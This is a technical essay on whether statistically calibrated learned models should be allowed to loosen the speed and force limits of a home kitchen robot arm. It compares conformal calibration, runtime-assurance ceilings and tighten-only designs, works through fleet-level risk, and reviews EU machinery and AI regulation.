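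Higher coverage did not mean fewer collisions. The robot with the fixed margin reached its goal without a collision in 99 or 100 of 100 runs, depending on how often it replanned. The adaptive version that keeps the formal guarantee did so in 98 or 96. When margins grow, the planner sometimes finds no permitted path, and in these tests the robot then kept following an old plan. A kitchen arm should instead return to its default limit.

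The robot's simulated people also moved by the same algorithm as the people in the tests, which favours Huang, Ji and colleagues' method. The method's formal guarantee is that the probability of avoiding a collision is at least 100% minus 5 percentage points for each person at each step. With ten people and five steps, this is below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

### When the robot causes the shift

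The crowd results suggest that behaviour would shift even in a kitchen where nothing else changed, because people respond to the robot. Someone who works beside an arm moving at 0.15 m/s may reach across its path without thinking. At 0.8 m/s the same person may snatch a hand back, stand further away, or hurry to finish before the arm returns. If the engineers calibrated at the lower speed, their data stop representing how people behave as soon as the gate opens.

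Recording again at the higher speed does not solve the problem. The new recordings give a new margin, which changes the moments at which the arm speeds up. People adjust to that too, which changes the margin needed.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car driving past a pedestrian who moves away from it, more strongly the closer it comes. The forecast ignores the car and has the pedestrian walking in a straight line. A margin calibrated on a pedestrian with no car nearby should have contained the whole path in 90% of runs. When the car used that margin to drive, coverage fell to nearly zero because the margin was about 30% too small. With recalibration after every batch of runs but no further correction, coverage was also near zero in the early batches and recovered only when the margin stopped changing. The simulation was designed to make the margin fail, but the scenario is plausible,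 since most people do step away from a car.

A margin calibrated only once can turn out too small or too large. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, simulated vehicles that predicted and avoided each other, and calibrated a margin once on 1,000 runs. Nobody could have told beforehand which way the error would go. With three vehicles all using such margins, the predictions missed 40.4% of the time against a target of 10%. With two vehicles, only one of which used a margin, they missed 0.3% of the time against a target of 15%. In the second case the margin was so large that the vehicle sometimes got stuck, and it reached its goal safely in 90.5% of runs, compared with 96.5% or more after repeated calibration.

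A wider margin isn't always safer, either. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a machine that must stay on one side of a line, but whose model has the motor's direction backwards. (CBFs and CLFs are control barrier functions and control Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to keep a system in a safe region or bring it to a target.) The engineers measure the model's error while a simple controller pushes gently in the right direction, and the machine is always safe during this time.

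They then give a new controller a margin large enough for 90% of those errors. The margin makes the controller push several times as hard in the direction that is safe according to the model, and the machine crosses the line in every run. Few models are that wrong, but a kitchen arm that swings wide to avoid one hand may pass closer to the other, in a part of the kitchen where nobody measured its errors.

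### Changing the limit in small steps

Binny and Dixit's remedy is to calibrate in rounds. The robot runs with its current margin, the engineers compute a new threshold from what happened, and they move the margin most of the way towards it:

new margin = (1 − γ) × old margin + γ × new threshold

In their tests, γ was 0.8 or 0.9. Four rounds of 250 runs, the same total as the single calibration, cut the miss rate with three vehicles from 40.4% to 11.0%. When they also retrained the predictor in each round, the miss rate fell to 7.1%, and collisions fell from 2.3% of runs to none in the test.

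The guarantee applies only once the margin and the behaviour have settled together, so it does not cover earlier rounds. Binny and Dixit prove that both settle if people's reactions are mild enough, but when they ran more rounds with three vehicles and no retraining, the margins began to change again.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues protect the rounds in between by adding an allowance for how much people might change their behaviour. The margin for the next round, r′, must satisfy

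r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

where r is the current margin and q is the threshold from the current round's recordings. The constant κ limits how much people's movements can change for a given change in the margin. A value of 0.3 means that shrinking the margin by 10 cm can increase the prediction errors by at most 3 cm. If κ is below 1 and q is smaller than r, the smallest margin that works is

r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)

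Suppose the kitchen arm starts with a very cautious margin of 60 cm, and the recordings give a threshold of 20 cm. With κ = 0.3, the next margin is (20 + 18)/1.3, or 29 cm. The engineers can't go straight to 20 cm, because that threshold is based on how people behave around an arm that keeps 60 cm away. If the next round of recordings gave a threshold of 32 cm, the engineers would know that κ was too low, since reducing the margin by 31 cm had raised the threshold by 12 cm. They can only discover such an error after a round in which the margin was too small.

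In the simulation with the pedestrian, this rule kept coverage at or above 90%, while the margin shrank from a conservative starting value and then stabilized. With a simulated drone flying among five others, the margin fell from 8 m to about 1 m in five rounds and coverage stayed above 90%. But the simpler methods had no collisions there either, because the other drones had learned to avoid everything.

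The later paper reports the same pattern for a simulated robot in a maze. Calibrating once covered 66.8% of runs against a target of 90%, recalibrating without the allowance covered 87.2%, and the corrected method covered 99.8%. All three methods were safe in every run. The corrections reliably restore coverage, but there is much less evidence that they prevent accidents.

The hard part in a home is κ, which relies on a small change in the arm's behaviour always causing a small change in the person's. That may hold for a pedestrian drifting away from a car. But a cook may ignore the arm at 0.3 and 0.4 m/s and jump at 0.5, and a toddler may find the faster arm interesting and come closer. Engineers can estimate κ from recordings, but the estimate applies only to people like those they recorded, at speeds they have already tried.

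Each round also takes a lot of data. If a round needs 600 wiping strokes with a hand nearby and the robot makes 20 of these a day, the round would last a month. The guarantee for each round has a chance δ of failing, and these chances add up. If δ is 5%, the theory gives no guarantee for 20 rounds taken together.

### Conformal policy control

A robot can calculate the weights that weighted conformal prediction needs when it changes its own policy. A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, so the robot can calculate exactly how much more or less likely the new policy is to take an action, even without knowing how the world will respond. Prinster and colleagues use this in conformal policy control, where data from a safe policy determine how far a new, more ambitious policy may depart from it.

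Suppose the kitchen arm approaches the counter either slowly or fast. The safe policy, π₀, goes fast in 5% of approaches. The new policy, π₁, has learned to save time and goes fast in 80%. The method mixes them by capping the new policy's probabilities at β times the safe policy's:

π_β(action) ∝ min(π₁(action), β × π₀(action))

The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A small β gives the safe policy, and a large β gives the new policy. At β = 4, for example, the fast approach gets min(0.80, 4 × 0.05) = 0.20 and the slow one gets min(0.20, 4 × 0.95) = 0.20, so after rescaling the arm takes the fast approach half the time.

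The engineers then choose a limit α on the average loss. Here the loss is 1 if the arm touches someone during an approach and 0 if it doesn't, and α is 2%. They record 1,000 approaches under the safe policy. Of the 950 slow ones, none ended in a contact, and of the 50 fast ones, one did. For each β they reweight the recordings by how much more often the mixed policy takes each action, and add one imaginary approach with the largest weight and the worst loss:

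estimated risk = (weight of approaches with a contact + largest weight) / (weight of all approaches + largest weight)

| β | Fast approaches | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 5% (the safe policy) | 0.2% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 33% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 50% | 1.98% |
| 8 | 67% | 2.6% |
| 16 | 80% (the new policy) | 3.1% |

The engineers search upwards from the safest β and stop before the first one that breaks the limit, as in Prinster and colleagues' version of conformal risk control. Here that β is just above 4, so the arm may go fast in half of its approaches.

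Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss of the chosen policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much β changes, in relative terms, when one recording is replaced by another. With B = 1 and α = 2%, each percentage point of ε adds almost a percentage point to the permitted risk. The table above is a poor case in this respect, because a single contact decides the result. Without it, the calculation would have allowed the new policy in full, and with a second one it would have allowed only a third of approaches to be fast.

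The proof also needs a safe policy whose risk is below α, and policies whose probabilities the robot can calculate. The safe policy must have some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take. A kitchen arm under a default limit never goes fast, so the cap for a fast approach is β × 0, which is zero for every β, and the method can never loosen the limit. To use the method, the manufacturer would have to let the arm exceed its default limit now and then to collect data, but exceeding the limit is what needs justifying. It could collect the data in a test kitchen with a dummy hand, but then the data would not come from the home.

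The other assumption is that the environment is stationary. Prinster and colleagues state this and add that if the mix of situations starts to drift, the engineers may have to recalibrate or accept some excess risk. Their weights correct for how often the arm goes fast, but not for how people react. Fifty fast approaches scattered among 950 slow ones will surprise people. If half of all approaches are fast, the family will get used to them, and may become more careful or less. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' allowance covers that kind of change, but it requires knowing κ.

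One dataset in the experiments, Robot Arm Kinematics, is a table of numbers, and no robot took part. The task was to choose which rows to learn from while avoiding those the researchers had marked as off-limits. With the limit on violations set at 20%, the method kept them at the target on all three datasets, and on some the restricted learner ended up more accurate than the unrestricted one.

In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences that stood in for biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon unusable. Limiting the unusable share to a level above 60% gave slightly better results than no limit, because the model wasted fewer attempts. A 60% limit is sensible there because an unusable sequence wastes only one test, but these results are weak evidence about whether the method would work at the low failure rates needed for a robot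 beside a child.

### From an average to a confidence level

Conformal policy control again guarantees the limit only on average over calibration sets. In the kitchen example, one contact in 50 fast approaches is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 9.1%. At that rate, an arm that goes fast half of the time would touch someone in about 4.6% of approaches, more than twice the limit. The theorem allows this for some unlucky manufacturers as long as the average across all of them stays within the limit.

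Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), three of whom helped develop the method, raise this objection in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*. They also point out that the proof requires exact weights. After several rounds of updating, calculating exact weights means accounting for every order in which the data could have arrived, and there are too many to do this. The earlier paper used an approximation without showing how close it was.

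Their alternative estimates the risk of every candidate policy and then asks how far the worst of these estimates might be too low. They call the 1 − δ quantile of this largest underestimate q, and allow a policy only if

estimated risk + q ≤ α

If q were known exactly, the chance that at least one unsafe policy passed this test would be at most δ, no matter how the risk varies between policies. Because the test covers all the candidates at once, the engineers can choose any approved policy.

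Guo and colleagues have to estimate q by resampling the data, and the guarantee then holds only in the limit as the number of rounds grows. A new robot has the fewest rounds in its first weeks, when it has the most to learn about the family. The method also assumes that situations keep arriving from the same distribution, and that a fallback policy with a known, acceptable risk is available. They tested it on a standard decision problem, question answering and filtering medical claims, but not on a machine that can hurt someone.

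## Should a calibrated gate be allowed to loosen a safety limit at all?

A conformal guarantee holds on average, or at best with a stated confidence, for people and rooms like those in the recorded data. Someone still has to decide whether that is enough to let a robot arm push harder near a child. One position is that a low enough failure rate is sufficient. Another is that the gate may loosen a limit only up to a hard ceiling that engineers have verified without the learned model. The strictest is that a learned signal may tighten a limit but never loosen it.

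### Allowing it if the failure rate is low enough

Levy and Perl propose a procedure for certifying a system using a statistical bound on its failure rate. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which it applies. A test then computes an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes if the bound is low enough. The authority, rather than the manufacturer, therefore decides how much risk is acceptable, and a later test against the same criteria can overturn the certificate. The procedure is modelled on aviation, where a flight-control function may fail at most once in a billion hours.

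For the kitchen arm, the authority might allow one wrong opening in ten million, in ordinary indoor light, with everyone in the room taller than 1.2 m. Thumm and colleagues calculated a bound of just under one dangerous failure in a million hours, which shows that the calculated failure rate can be low enough, at least for one test person.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that safety claims hold only inside a system's operating domain, and that in complex surroundings it is hard to tell when the system has left it. A four-year-old who walks into the kitchen takes the arm outside the conditions its certificate covers, and the arm has only its cameras to detect this. If the authority widens the domain to include everyone who might walk in, the manufacturer has to test on all of them. Levy and Perl's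 tool doesn't remove that burden, because the difference between an adult's hand and a child's is not a small random change to an image.

The default limits also rest on assumptions, including the 1.6 m/s walking speed and a contact formula that underestimates the force on trapped hands, so supporters can fairly object to demanding certainty only from the learned part. But anyone with a force gauge can find an error in the contact formula in an afternoon, while the search for images on which a network fails has no obvious end. A failure rate could justify a gate in a factory cell where the same trained adults do the same job every day, but nobody has yet produced a comparable figure for a home.

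### Allowing it under a ceiling that does not depend on the model

Engineers call the ceiling approach *runtime assurance*. An unverified controller does the work while a small program, the decision module, watches for rising risk and hands control to a verified controller when necessary. Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, sort situations into four levels, called safer, safe, unsafe and bad, and let the unverified controller act only at the "safer" level. Engineers then have to prove two things:

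- The decision module checks often enough that it cannot miss a bad situation between two checks.
- Once the system has left the "safer" level, the verified controller can bring it back within a fixed time without passing through a bad situation.

In one example, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing. It is at the "safer" level if its distance from the crossing is at least its stopping distance plus the distance it would cover in a few moments at its current speed. The lower levels require a smaller margin beyond the stopping distance.

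Suppose, for illustration, that the kitchen arm uses allowances of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 seconds. At 0.8 m/s it needs 14 cm to stop, so the boundaries between levels lie 38, 30 and 22 cm from the hand. If the hand approaches at 1.6 m/s, the gap closes at 2.4 m/s and crosses the 8 cm between boundaries in 33 milliseconds. The module therefore has to check about 30 times a second to notice every change of level. When the arm moves at 0.15 m/s, the boundaries are only 1.5 cm apart, and the module has less than 9 milliseconds to notice each change.

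Nigam and Talcott ran into the same crowding at low speeds, which made recovery hard to prove. They solved this by counting any sufficiently slow vehicle as "safer", whatever its distance. The kitchen arm's default limit can serve as a similar threshold, provided that contact at that speed is tolerable.

This design is attractive because nobody has to certify the network. In *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026), only the recovery mode needs an accurate model, and the guarantee lasts as long as a certified switch to that mode remains within reach. The system still needs to know which states it can recover from. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that working this out as the machine moves takes more computing power, while working it out beforehand for every context makes the machine more cautious. The paper's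 compromise is to do most of the computation beforehand. Its run-time calculation took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case. A safety argument has to use the worst case, which is still only about 8% of the 50-millisecond control period.

Slow software can also make the ceiling fail. Carnegie Mellon University's *Certifiable Distributed Runtime Assurance* (2017) describes unverified software that badly overruns its time slot. The program enforcing the limit then has no output to evaluate, so it acts late on old sensor readings, and inertia carries the machine into an unsafe state. Large vision models are obvious candidates for such overruns. Running the ceiling on its own processor prevents a slow gate from delaying it.

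The ceiling also has to be independent of the gate's sensors. Nigam and Talcott's proofs assume that the positions of the car and the crossing are known. If the arm's ceiling and gate use the same network to locate hands, one error can make both fail. Near people, the ceiling therefore has to be either a fixed cap or a limit that depends on a separately certified sensor, such as a range finder or touch-sensitive skin.

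### What the gate adds if the ceiling is already safe

If every speed and force the ceiling allows is safe, the arm could always run at the ceiling, and the gate would add nothing to safety. Otherwise, a wrong decision by the gate can still hurt someone, and the ceiling only limits how badly. The kitchen arm's ceiling of 1 m/s and 200 N allows unsafe settings. At 1 m/s the arm carries 2.1 J, more than four times the limit for a blunt blow to the hand, and 200 N is too much for a trapped hand.

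A speed ceiling that is safe without any model has to be lower, by an amount that depends on where the arm is. If force grows in proportion to speed, the worst arm that Kirschner and colleagues measured would need to stay below about 0.18 m/s to keep the force on a trapped hand under 280 N. For a blunt gripper in open space, the energy limits that Thumm and colleagues used allow 0.48 m/s.

| Speed limit | Time for 20 m of movement |
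|---|---|
| Default, 0.15 m/s | 133 s |
| Safe ceiling where fingers could be trapped, 0.18 m/s | 111 s |
| Safe ceiling in open space, 0.48 m/s | 42 s |
| Looser limit, 0.8 m/s | 25 s |

Near drawers and walls, a safe ceiling leaves the gate almost no room to raise the limit. In open space, a fixed limit of 0.48 m/s saves 85% of the time the gate could save at 0.8 m/s, and setting it requires only a map of the surfaces.

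A gate under a safe ceiling can still protect objects and spare people unpleasant bumps. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an instruction not to exceed 5 N on a cable, a small fraction of what a hand can bear. A model could hold the arm to 5 N near cables and glasses and allow 100 N on an oak drawer. A mistake would then break a glass or wear out a drawer runner. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) reasonably counts damage to objects as a safety failure alongside harm to people. Under that definition, a claim of improved safety under a ceiling may refer only to objects.

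Force limits for the body do not account for injuries from objects the robot moves or holds. A few newtons may be enough to slide a pan of hot oil off the hob, and no speed is safe if the gripper is holding a knife point-first. A steady push can also knock someone over without bruising them. The kitchen arm's default limit is 100 N, but by a rough static calculation, 16 N applied half a metre above the floor will tip over a 12 kg toddler who does not step back (118 N of weight × 7 cm from the centre of the feet to their edge, divided by 50 cm).

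A ceiling is verified only against the injuries its designers listed. If that list includes every injury that could plausibly happen, a gate beneath the ceiling is harmless and moderately useful. Otherwise, the ceiling still helps by making injuries milder, but the gate needs its own statistical evidence.

### Letting the model tighten limits only

The case against any loosening starts with how learned models fail. Hodge and colleagues distinguish three causes, using the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the detector's operating domain. A rare European sign lies inside the domain but appears in too few training images. In the third case, the detector fails to learn a sign during training even though nothing was wrong with the data. A familiarity score has a fair chance of flagging the Chinese sign but very little chance of flagging the third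 kind of failure.

The error therefore gives no warning, and every robot running the same network shares it. If the network mistakes a quilted oven glove for a tea towel, it endangers every kitchen with such a glove on the same day, whereas a worn brake endangers only one. If the learned signal can only tighten the limit, a missed alarm leaves the default limit in place, and people are no worse off than without the model.

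A manufacturer could get around this rule by calling 0.8 m/s the default and letting the model "tighten" it to 0.15 m/s whenever a hand might be near. The arm would move exactly as it does with a gate that loosens the limit, and failing to detect a hand would be just as dangerous. The rule is meaningful only if the default is safe without the model, and a verified ceiling has to meet the same condition.

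For such a limit, the ceiling view and the tighten-only view allow the same speeds. Under the tighten-only view, the arm runs at the safe ceiling until the model slows it. Under the ceiling view, it runs slowly until the model lets it speed up to the ceiling. If the camera fails, the tighten-only arm carries on at the ceiling, while the other slows down. If the ceiling really is safe, the faster arm could break glasses but should not injure anyone. The serious disagreement is about limits that are safe only when the model is right, such as 180 N on a drawer.

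Refusing those looser limits also has drawbacks. If the robot can't open the drawer, an elderly owner may climb on a chair and pull at it herself. A slower arm is also in people's way for longer. Both drawbacks are plausible, but an advocate of the looser limit would have to show that they outweigh the injuries it causes, and nobody has measured the drawbacks or the injuries in homes.

### What a 5% miss rate means across ten thousand homes

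This calculation uses made-up inputs to show how the two sides might compare. A robot requests the looser limit 50 times a day, a hazard is present in 1 of 1,000 requests, and the gate opens anyway in 5% of those cases.

50 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.0025 missed hazards a day

That is one every 400 days in a single home, so a family might well own the robot for a year without seeing one. Across 10,000 homes, it is 25 a day.

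If the robot works eight hours a day, each home has 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ missed hazards per hour, about 310 times the limit for dangerous failures at performance level d. Most missed hazards would probably not injure anyone. If one in 100 does, the injury rate per home is still three times that limit, and the fleet injures about 91 people a year. A gate that just met level d would still have 29 dangerous failures a year across the fleet.

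The gate would need a miss rate of 0.016% to bring the missed hazards themselves down to level d. Showing that rate with 95% confidence takes about 19,000 hazardous test cases with no misses.

The benefit of loosening the limit is saved time. If every opening of the gate saves 108 seconds, as it does for a 20 m wipe at 0.8 m/s, each home gains 90 minutes of robot time a day, or 600 hours for every missed hazard and 60,000 hours for every injury. The time saved is the robot's, and much of the work could happen at night, when nobody is waiting for it.

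Because the three inputs multiply, halving any one of them halves the result. But the manufacturer's guess could be further off for some inputs than for others. The ranges below are also invented, though a 50% miss rate is plausible given how badly some detectors did on new tasks.

| Input | Central guess | Range | Missed hazards a day in 10,000 homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per home per day | 50 | 20 to 100 | 10 to 50 |
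| Requests with a hazard present | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.25 to 250 |
| Hazards the gate misses | 5% | 1% to 50% | 5 to 250 |

How often a hazard is present matters most because it has the widest range. It depends on who lives in the home, so the manufacturer can't estimate it from a calibration set of staged hazards. The manufacturer can count requests in its logs and test the miss rate, but it can learn how often fingers are in drawers only by watching families.

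Errors in the inputs also tend to occur together. Suppose all the hazards occur in the one home in ten that has a toddler, and a hazard is present in 1 of 100 requests there. The fleet still has 25 missed hazards a day, but each of those 1,000 homes averages one every 40 days. If few of the calibration homes had toddlers and the gate misses half of these hazards, the fleet has 250 missed hazards a day and each of those homes averages one every four days.

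The best reply to the worry about shared errors is that a large fleet should at least reveal a problem quickly, but this holds only if the manufacturer can see the misses. Suppose an update raises the miss rate from 5% to 50%, and the manufacturer tries it in 100 homes first. With the original inputs, those homes would have 2.5 missed hazards a day but only one injury about every 40 days, so a two-week trial that counted injuries would probably find none. If the manufacturer then released the update to all 10,000 homes, it would injure two or three people a day.

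### What laws and standards require

The EU Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, as a note for the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms, although older guides give 14 January. It replaces the Machinery Directive without a transition period, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), an article by the law firm Gowling WLG. Two of the Regulation's requirements matter for a gate.

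One is an outside assessment. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists the products that a third party must always assess, including safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". That wording clearly covers a gate that adjusts its own threshold in the home, as adaptive conformal inference does. It is less clear whether it covers a network whose weights never change after it leaves the factory. Gowling WLG reads it broadly, as requiring the assessment for any machinery that uses machine learning for a safety function.

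The other requirement resembles a hard ceiling. As Gowling WLG describes it, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within defined limits however that behaviour evolves.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July. The text on EUR-Lex moves machinery to a different part of the Act's annex, so most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI no longer apply to it directly. In practice, a manufacturer should not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to *Machinery regulation 2023 1230 what the digital omnibus on AI changes*, an analysis by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

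The amendment also redefines "safety component". It excludes AI that only optimises performance or adds convenience, and a manufacturer could describe a gate that speeds up wiping that way. But it includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. A gate that can raise the force on a trapped hand to 180 N is therefore a safety component, while one that operates below a limit safe for every contact may not be. A gate that could at worst break crockery is harder to classify, because the general definition mentions danger to property but the clause that overrides the performance exemption does not.

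Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that up to 18 months could pass between the Machinery Regulation's start date and the new AI requirements. Its example is a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, gives no warning, and leaves no record of why it failed. Until those requirements apply, systems that meet the AI Act's harmonised standards will count as meeting the machinery requirements for high-risk AI, but the critics reply that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee.

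None of these texts sets a maximum miss rate, so a manufacturer with a sound statistical bound has no legal figure to compare it with. Levy and Perl criticize the same gap in AI regulation generally. The consolidated Machinery Regulation does require warnings about risks that remain after all protective measures, and instructions for non-professional users must suit their general level of education. If the 5% miss rate were real, the manual would have to explain it in terms a family could understand.

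International standards do not fill the gap either. ISO 10218 treats speed and force limits as safety functions with a required reliability, so a gate that resets one on a factory robot must meet that reliability too, but the standard does not cover home robots. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, offers guidance but no binding requirements. It separates AI that is part of a safety function from AI that is outside it but can make it act more often. A gate that decides how hard the arm may press on a hand is part of the safety function, while a gate beneath an independent ceiling is outside it. If that second gate often drives the arm up against the ceiling, though, the ceiling's rare faults matter more. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission have been drafting a successor, TS 22440, which is meant to contain requirements.
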